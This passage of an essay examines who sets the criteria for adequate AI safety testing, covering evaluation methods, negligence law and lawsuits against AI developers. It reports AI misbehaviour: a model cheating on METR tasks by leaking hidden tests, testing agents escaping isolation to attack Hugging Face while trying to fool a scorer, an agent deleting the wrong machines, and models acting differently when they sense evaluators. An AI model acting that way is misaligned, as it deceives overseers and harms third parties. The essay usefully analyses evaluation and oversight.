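# Who decides what counts as reasonable AI safety testing

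## What AI safety tests measure and what the law leaves open

AI safety testing checks whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, whether it behaves as its developers intend, and whether its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests in-house and involve outside organisations in some of them. A single structured test is called an evaluation. When a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the evaluations and the company's conclusions.

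Governments have started to require AI safety testing, mostly in general terms. A developer must act "reasonably", follow the "state of the art" or reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, but the legal texts seldom specify which tests would suffice. Voluntary pledges are no more specific. In late September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document promising to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But evaluators told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are no settled standards for how they work with companies or what their reports contain. Meanwhile, developers have written their own frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, built on its earlier policy, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European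 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The more choices a safety test involves, the more the law's general wording leaves open. Tests involve more choices than readers would guess from a single percentage in a system card.

### Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, for instance whether it can break into a server. Behaviour evaluations measure what the model tends to do during ordinary work, including things nobody asked for. In safeguard evaluations, testers attack the refusals, filters and monitoring around the model and record what gets through.

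OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards for a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. To test capability, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Sol, the largest of the three, through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for the earlier GPT-5.5. The institute added that its test networks are simpler and smaller than real ones. To test behaviour, OpenAI replayed past internal coding sessions with the new model, and an automated monitor graded the outcomes for severity from 0 to 4. Sol more often reached level 3, conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one session, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, but Sol could not find them and ran the clean-up on three others. OpenAI judged the absolute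 rate of such behaviour low. To test the safeguards, human attackers worked alongside an automated search for universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many topics). The search used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

A developer can still release a model that scores high on capability tests, but it must add safeguards, and the case for release then depends on the safeguard tests. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI gave its highest risk rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

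### One test from threat to release

The virology test in the GPT-5.6 card is a good one to follow, because OpenAI documents it fully and the result was not close.

Safety testing begins with the choice of a threat. OpenAI makes that choice in its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks a developer tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides. Under this policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability qualifies for the closest tracking only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research met these criteria. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological threats in a second tier for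 further study. It handles lesser harms outside this procedure, though a different definition of "severe" would have included some of them.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give "meaningful" help to a novice in creating a known biological threat. A novice is someone with only a basic technical background. "Meaningful" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable", so the company's policy doesn't resolve the vagueness of the statute.

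Testing this directly would mean letting novices build weapons, which would be unethical, so OpenAI tests it indirectly. It hypothesises that a main obstacle for novices is hands-on laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed, and it uses four sets of questions to measure that. If the real obstacle is something else, such as obtaining materials, even accurate scores are less useful.

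One of the four sets consists of 350 virology problems from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. Virologists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the problems. Each problem describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in sixteen tries with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten. Partial credit would raise the scores of both models and experts and might change the gap between them.

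Testers then have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because nobody gave it the right tools, instructions or time. Elicitation has no natural stopping point. OpenAI tried several methods and still describes its results as a lower bound, since further training or a better set-up could draw out more.

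Sol scored 55.5%, which means little without a threshold for comparison. SecureBio had given its problems to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%; an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that to 31%, as an estimate for the 80th percentile, and treated it as the level that should cause alarm. It could have used the average or best expert's score instead, but the choice hardly matters here because Sol scored more than 24 points above the threshold.

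OpenAI also uses a related test of 60 questions on tacit knowledge, with an alarm threshold of 80%. Models refuse to answer some of the questions, and how those refusals are counted can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. GPT-5.4, an earlier model, scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 83.8% when they counted as right ones. OpenAI now reports both figures and adjusts for refusals when it compares a model with the threshold. This is the cautious approach, because an attacker who gets past a refusal gets the model's answer, but it credits the model with some answers it would have got wrong.

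Someone then has to interpret the scores together. The GPT-5.6 family exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, but two of those three may now be too easy to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. On the fourth, about errors in published laboratory protocols, Sol scored 43.5%, below the 54% threshold. OpenAI treated all three models as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might later change the conclusion. It ruled out the top rating, "Critical", because no model reached the threshold on any of three further tests. Two of those thresholds rest on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists; OpenAI calls the third preliminary.

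OpenAI makes the decision internally. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the threat models and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI took the stricter option at several points, so discretion does not always lead to leniency. But OpenAI chose which threat to test for, what stand-in to use, how much effort to put in and where to set the threshold, and it also interpreted the result.

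OpenAI can also change the tests. With GPT-5.6 it replaced part of its test suite for AI self-improvement, and its reasons were reasonable. One old test had become too easy, and another contained problems that no one could solve under test conditions. OpenAI can also change what a test result requires it to do. Under its 2025 framework, a Critical rating meant halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type and began rewriting the framework, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had become the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. The pause was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI was also revising the rules for what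 should happen after its own model reached the threshold.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Most changes of method would have left the virology score much the same, but an estimate that METR (2026) published in June did change with the method. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by the time a human would need, not by how long the model runs, as eWeek explained in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

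Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, to raise its score. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to treat these attempts.

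| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the test can reliably measure |

Each way of scoring the attempts has some merit. Counting them as failures measures whether the model can do the task as set, but it hides the security-relevant skill a model shows when it breaks into the test to find the answer. Counting them as successes recognizes that skill, but also gives credit for problems the model never solved. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so that choice isn't neutral either. The lowest estimate put Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude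 Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest was nearly seven working weeks. Suppose a law required extra safeguards from 50 hours upwards. On the same recorded runs, Sol would be exempt if the attempts were counted as failures, but covered if they were counted as successes or discarded.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR also warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

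### Why science does not close the gap

Better statistics would help with some of this but would not remove the larger difficulty of inferring from a test what a model will do elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, said there is no single answer to whether a given set of evaluations is sufficient. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, likewise found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

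Models also react to being tested. Krywko describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks constant and varied who the model was supposedly talking to. Answers tended to be more cautious when the supposed user worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person. OpenAI found that Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did on a suite of evaluations, but hardly ever when the test replayed real conversations. Testing with replayed conversations may therefore be one remedy, at least for behaviour that shows up in ordinary use.

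Evaluations can still provide useful evidence. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, and a margin as large as the one on the virology test leaves little room for dispute. But researchers have no agreed answer to when a developer has tested enough, which is the question the legal terms raise.

### The Hugging Face break-in

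Running a test can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with their safeguards reduced. It used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. The investigators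 had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), counted this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

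### Who has a stake in the criteria

Hugging Face had an interest in how OpenAI tested its models but no say in it, and many others are in a similar position. Frontier developers want to release models on time while avoiding disasters, lawsuits and lost trust. Downstream firms, which build products on the models, need reliable access and want to know who pays when something goes wrong. External evaluators can't do their work without access to models. Governments have to protect the public, and many also want a strong domestic AI industry. Some, including the British government, run their own tests. Insurers want criteria for pricing losses. Academic researchers want methods and data they can check.

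Campaigners and civil-society groups disagree among themselves about which harms to test for. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, a law whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. The members of the public who would fall ill in an epidemic, or whose hospital would lose its computers in an attack, have the most at stake but usually no say in where thresholds are set.

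Developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, which would ruin a developer too. But a developer bears most of the losses from a delayed release and only a fraction of the harm from a disaster, so it can decide in good faith on less testing than the public would choose.

From here it is a short step to the suspicion that the most influential parties will settle what counts as adequate. The suspicion does not depend on bad faith, and it does not imply that every threshold is too lax. It does assume that liability, publicity, rival firms and public agencies push back too weakly to cancel the advantage. Set out as an argument, it runs:

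1. The law requires adequate testing without defining it. The choice of tasks, effort, scoring and alarm level remains open.
2. Science does not yet settle what is adequate. Competent testers can defend different criteria, and the criteria can yield opposite results.
3. Someone fills the gap before a court or regulator does, because a developer needs a threshold on the day it decides about a release.
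4. The capacity to fill the gap is unequal. Developers hold the models, the internal records and most of the computing power, while SecureBio, for one, had four business days to test Astra before its release.
5. The parties with the most capacity have interests that differ from the public's, above all on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

Conclusion: the criteria for adequate testing will lean towards the interests of those parties.

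## What "reasonable" means in law and how far industry custom decides it

Recent AI statutes and pledges leave the criteria for AI testing open, which is why some people suspect that influential parties will settle them. But "reasonable" is an old legal term, and judges have a method for applying it to activities that no legislature has considered. If that method gave clear answers for AI testing, developers would have much less room to set the criteria themselves.

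The method comes from negligence law, a branch of tort law, which lets people sue whoever harmed them. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a prudent person or firm would take in the circumstances. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), an American company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people it has no contract with. Frontier developers therefore had a legal duty of care before any legislature passed an AI law. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, which closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in two years later, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment.

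Negligence depends on whether someone took enough care, so harm alone does not prove it. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not necessarily negligent. Speeding at night on a winding residential road may well be.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before, and the court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner is at fault if

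B < P × L.

Hand had no figures to put into his formula. He pointed to the crowded wartime harbour and the short January days, and concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Courts still weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of further precautions, usually without arithmetic.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the relevant P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on an extra test before release to guard against a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The test would let the developer find and fix some weaknesses, lowering the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. That reduction of 8 in 10,000 averts an expected loss of $8 million, four times the cost of the test, so a developer that skips the test has not taken reasonable care.

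Suppose instead that the true chances are 1 in 50,000 without the test and 1 in 250,000 with it. The test still removes four-fifths of the risk, but it prevents only $160,000 in expected harm, so a prudent firm may leave it out. With these costs, the test is worth running only if the starting risk is above 1 in 4,000.

Whoever estimates P, the probability of harm, therefore largely decides what is reasonable. A barge owner could estimate it from records of past accidents, but AI developers have no such record of catastrophes, and it would take many thousands of comparable releases to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 50,000 by counting. The estimate has to come from threat models, indirect tests and expert judgement, and the developer controls most of these. In a lawsuit, the claimant can demand internal documents and hire experts to contest the estimate, but those experts will work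 largely from data that the developer chose to collect.

The developer also knows most about B, the cost of the extra test. If the test delays the release by a week, the developer may put that cost at $20 million instead of $2 million, and then reasonable care would not require the test even on the higher estimate of risk. A sceptical expert could answer that some of the lost revenue goes to a rival, so society loses less than the company does, but the expert would need the company's sales forecasts to make that argument.

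Claimants can try to use developers' own risk estimates against them. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for the groups, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's filing for a share sale, which warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

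Such statements make it hard for a developer to argue later that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. They are much less useful as values of P in the Hand formula. Amodei's 25% covers every developer and every way things could go wrong, whereas the formula requires an estimate of how much one precaution by one company lowers the chance of a particular harm. Someone who accepts the 25% still can't judge from it whether another week of virology testing was worth the money.

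### Custom as evidence, and its limits

Because these numbers are so hard to prove, lawyers often argue instead about industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do. Custom is informative because if most firms take a precaution, it must be affordable, and if none do, they may have learned that it isn't worth the trouble. American courts usually treat a failure to follow safety customs and standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A firm that does follow them has good evidence in its favour but can still lose.

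The classic authority for this is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. A receiver cost little compared with a barge full of coal, but the owners could say that the trade had not generally adopted radios. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care is required.

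Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use the case to argue that "reasonable practice" overrides common practice for AI developers too. They describe going without a radio as common practice among tugs at the time, but the trial judge had found that coastal tugs used radio almost universally, and Hand wrote that there was no custom at all, because some tugs had sets and some did not. His famous sentence about a whole calling therefore went further than the case required. The decision is solid authority for requiring a precaution that some firms already take, but weaker authority for requiring one that the entire trade has rejected.

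That distinction matters for AI because developers' practices differ. Suppose one developer gives outside testers two months with each new model, and its rivals give them four days. Someone suing a rival after an accident could cite the first developer's practice to show that longer access was feasible. Careful firms therefore have some influence over what the law expects of careless ones, but only if outsiders can find out what each firm does. And because AI has so few leading companies, a single firm that cuts back its testing can noticeably weaken the evidence of good practice.

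The Supreme Court of Washington State went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen her ophthalmologists for years about trouble with her contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure when she was 32, by which time glaucoma had permanently damaged her sight. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had it. The court accepted that this was the custom but still found the doctors negligent, reasoning that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and that blindness is grave and irreversible.

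The ruling looks like an application of the Hand formula, but the court considered the cost of a single test rather than the cost of testing every patient. At a hypothetical $10 per test, doctors would spend $250,000 on tests for every case they found, plus the cost of following up false alarms. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that, but the question is closer than the court made it seem, and the doctors' custom may have reflected a considered judgement about it.

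*Helling* was unusual because courts traditionally defer to custom in medical malpractice cases. A doctor who did what competent colleagues ordinarily do has normally met the legal standard, and a patient usually needs another doctor to testify otherwise. The usual reasons for this deference are that jurors cannot judge medical technique and that a profession with its own training and ethics can be trusted to set standards. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do, rather than what doctors customarily do, but other courts have rarely followed *Helling* in requiring a medical test that the profession did not use.

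Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a law that tied the standard back to the skill and learning of the profession. Four years later, in *Gates v. Jensen*, the state's Supreme Court held that *Helling* still applied. The law required the care that other practitioners "possessed", and the court reasoned that doctors can possess more skill than they habitually use. Still, legislators acted within about a year of a ruling that a profession disliked, so a court's decision on what is reasonable need not be final.

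AI developers would benefit greatly from the deference that doctors enjoy, and they could point to the same difficulty for jurors, but the comparison is otherwise weak. Safety testing of frontier models lacks the licensing, shared training and long record of outcomes that medicine has, and the companies that set its customs are racing to release products. A patient also chooses a doctor and can discuss the risks of treatment, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

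### Four phrases that are easy to confuse

Lawmakers and companies use "reasonable", "industry best practice", "state of the art" and "acceptable risk" almost interchangeably, but these phrases raise different questions, which different people would answer.

| Phrase | The question | Who would supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Did the firm take the precautions that the risk justified? | Judges and juries, after the event, from expert testimony and evidence of custom |
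| Industry best practice | What do the most careful firms do? | Leading developers, and the associations or committees that write their practices down |
| State of the art | What is the best that anyone can do at present? | Researchers and specialist testers, including some outside the industry |
| Acceptable risk | How much danger may remain after all the precautions? | A legislature or regulator, or the developer if the law names nobody |

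Industry custom, best practice and the state of the art can each require a different test. Suppose most developers use written questions to test a model's usefulness for biological weapons. One developer also runs a laboratory study in which novices attempt harmless tasks with the model's help, and a university group has just published a better method that no company has adopted. Custom would require the written questions, best practice would require the laboratory study, and the state of the art might require the university's method. Reasonable care could require any of the three, depending on what each would cost and how much risk it would remove.

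A "state of the art" standard, which sounds the most demanding, still requires someone to decide when a published method is proven enough to count. In American product liability cases, some courts have read the phrase as the most advanced technology feasible, and others as little more than what the industry was doing. If a court chose the second reading for AI, companies could keep the standard low by being slow to adopt what researchers had developed.

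"Acceptable risk" differs from the others because no test can establish it. A developer might run every known evaluation and still be left with a danger that the public would refuse to bear. More testing would not help in that case, and the developer should not release the model. Scientists can estimate the remaining danger, but deciding how much of it to tolerate, and for what benefits, is a political question.

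### AI developers in court

So far courts have said little about how a developer should test a frontier model. The closest they have come to a ruling on reasonable care is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had made up damaging claims about Mark Walters, a radio host, in response to a journalist. The journalist found out that the claims were false within about an hour and a half and never published them.

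Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court measured OpenAI against a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience typical of the profession. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge as noting that Walters had not identified the procedures a publisher in OpenAI's position would use, or shown that OpenAI fell short of them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken output. The judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, and Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes her as citing the company's "industry-leading efforts" and its repeated warnings to users.

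Walters' lawyer had argued, following *The T.J. Hooper*, that a prudent man would not release a system that invents false statements about people, whatever other companies do. The ABA Journal reports that Judge Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Holding OpenAI liable for running a fallible system would amount to strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how careful the defendant was.

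*Walters* fits the suspicion about influence well. The court measured the defendant against its industry, relied on the defendant's expert for evidence about that industry, and treated being ahead of rivals as being careful enough. But the case is limited as a guide to other claims, because defamation law has its own version of negligence, tied to what publishers normally do. The judge also held that the output was not defamatory, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages, so he would have lost under a stricter standard too. A claimant with real injuries and a good expert might do much better.

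Claimants have since alleged graver injuries. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her son's dependency on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. According to Fathom, the court let her negligence claim go ahead on the theory that the developers knew of the dangers when they released the product. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled his safety team and squeezed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to keep up with competitors. A claimant who can prove something like that can compare the testing with what the company itself had planned, and does not need to show what rivals would have done.

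Other cases may end before anyone examines the tests. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families say ChatGPT contributed to the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). In November it asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). If the court finds no duty, it won't have to decide whether OpenAI was careful. Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, a concept van der Merwe and colleagues call "somewhat nebulous and pliable". They expect developers' public warnings about misuse to help claimants on this point.

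State governments have become the most active litigants. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 on ten counts, including common law negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued the company in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). These cases mainly concern chatbots' effects on their users, while California's case concerns how a developer runs its tests.

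### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and told the public that its testing was under strict control. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

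The suit rests on unfair competition and public nuisance law, although much of it reads like a negligence case. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026), the state says that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and anyone online outweighs any benefit to society. This is the same kind of weighing as in the Hand formula, except that the state counts the danger to everybody instead of the loss to one injured claimant.

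California's choice of claims avoids some of the problems that defeated the plaintiff in Walters. The state can compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct to argue that the company misled the public, so it does not have to establish what a typical developer does. The weakness of this approach is that a developer that had promised less would be harder to accuse of deception, though the nuisance claim would remain.

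The other remedies California wants matter more than the fines. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants an injunction, a court order to change how the company behaves. A judge who granted one might have to define adequate containment and monitoring, which neither the statutes nor the pledges do.

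OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He was talking to the press, not setting out a legal defence, but his remark is close to an argument from custom. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, losing control of agents could be careless even if every laboratory does it. His argument is stronger if he meant that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents, since the law does not require the impossible. Even then, a court could ask whether OpenAI should have run the tests before it knew how to contain them. In the statement that CBS News published in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri also said that OpenAI, while defending itself, would work with the Attorney General to advance "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

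### Whether courts have the last word

Defenders of the courts can fairly object that none of this supports the suspicion about industry influence. Companies may write policies and lobby legislators, but a judge or jury can declare the whole industry careless, as Hand said and the *Helling* court did. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law may be harder for an industry to capture than a regulator, because cases come before many courts in many states. Expecting to be sued also gives a developer reason to keep records of its tests and fix the weaknesses they reveal, even if it never loses a case.

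Courts rule late and rarely. A final judgment can come years or decades after a claim, and the great majority of viable tort claims end in settlements, which compensate claimants, but other companies learn little from them about what the law requires. Fathom asks readers to imagine a juror deciding whether an AI company chose reasonable evaluations ten years earlier, when the field was young and disorderly. A decision that late would be of little use to a developer planning its next release. The delay is real, though Fathom has an interest in this conclusion because it wants independent verifiers to set the standard in advance.

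When courts do rule, they depend on evidence from the industry. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open, and it has published technical and independent reports on the attack. If a state attorney general with subpoena powers struggles to find out what happened in a developer's tests, a private claimant will usually struggle more. Voluntary guidance can partly fill this gap. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts may give legal weight to documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency, even though no company has to follow it. Claimants would then have a standard from outside the defendant company, and it would be well worth influencing how such documents are drafted.

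A developer that tests less than its rivals runs a serious legal risk, but one that tests much more gains only a little extra protection. Liability therefore does more to make lagging developers match industry custom than to raise the custom itself. It may not do even that for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, however large the harm. Although courts are best placed to punish a developer that ignored its own warnings or broke its own promises, they are poorly placed to choose between two tests that competent people would defend, which is the choice a developer faces before each release.

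## Rules, open standards and required plans

When two tests are both defensible, a legislature could write one into the statute so that courts don't have to choose between them. Legislators have seldom done this for AI. Industry pressure may be part of the reason, but even a lawmaker unaffected by it might choose a general standard, because a detailed rule takes a lot of work to write and can soon be out of date.

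In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, who works on law and economics at Harvard, distinguishes rules from open standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. With an open standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge or an official decides afterwards what speed was reasonable.

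*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats timing and detail as separate matters, though people often take the difference between rules and standards to be one of precision. A rule on driving speed can be a single number or hundreds of pages on road surfaces, weather and tyres. Many of the mistakes people blame on rules come from too little detail. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers developers that use at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, which leaves out a dangerous model trained with less. A longer rule could cover some of those models and would still be a rule.

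### What it costs to decide early

Officials writing a rule on AI testing have to study the tests, consult experts and settle disputes before they know which models will appear. An open standard postpones that work, but everyone who needs to know what the law requires then has to do some of it, including the developer's lawyers before a release, the regulator who checks on them, and the court if there is a lawsuit. The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends heavily on how often people will apply the law.

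Some invented figures show how this works. A rule costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million each time somebody applies it to a model. An open standard costs $1 million to write and $0.6 million per application, because experts have to argue about what it demands. After n applications, the total costs in millions of dollars are:

Rule: 10 + 0.1n

Open standard: 1 + 0.6n

The rule costs $9 million more than the open standard at the start but $0.5 million less each time it is applied, so the totals are equal after 18 applications, at $11.8 million each. After that the rule is cheaper, and by 100 applications it has cost $20 million, compared with $61 million for the open standard. Drivers and police officers apply traffic law millions of times, which is a good reason to use a rule such as a speed limit.

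If the rule expires every year because new models have outgrown its tests, the count of applications toward the threshold restarts each year. The threshold is 18 applications in the first year. It rises to 20 in later years because the regulator has to spend another $10 million on each new rule, while the open standard is already written. Five developers that each release three major models a year would produce only 15 applications a year. Over five years, the annual rules would cost $57.5 million and the open standard $46 million. A single rule that lasted all five years would have cost $17.5 million.

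Rapid change in an industry with few developers therefore favours open standards, at least on these figures. But if the regulator could update the rule for $4 million a year, eight applications a year would justify the expense. Lawmakers can also write rules for the parts of a duty that go out of date slowly and leave the rest to open standards. Reporting deadlines, for example, don't become obsolete when a new model is released. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists a deadline of 15 days for most critical safety incidents under SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act.

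An open standard can become more like a rule over time. Once a court has held that reasonable care requires a certain test, other developers can look up the ruling instead of paying experts to predict what a court would require. But such rulings are rare, and a ruling about a test that nobody uses any more is of limited help.

The totals also don't show who pays. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of writing a rule, while developers, claimants and courts bear most of the cost of applying an open standard. A legislature with a small budget may therefore prefer the open standard even if it costs society more. The totals also leave out the harm that the law is meant to prevent. If a dangerous model passes an obsolete test, or developers misread an open standard, the resulting harm could far exceed the cost of writing rules. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to obey the law when they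 can cheaply find out beforehand what it requires.

### Requiring a result

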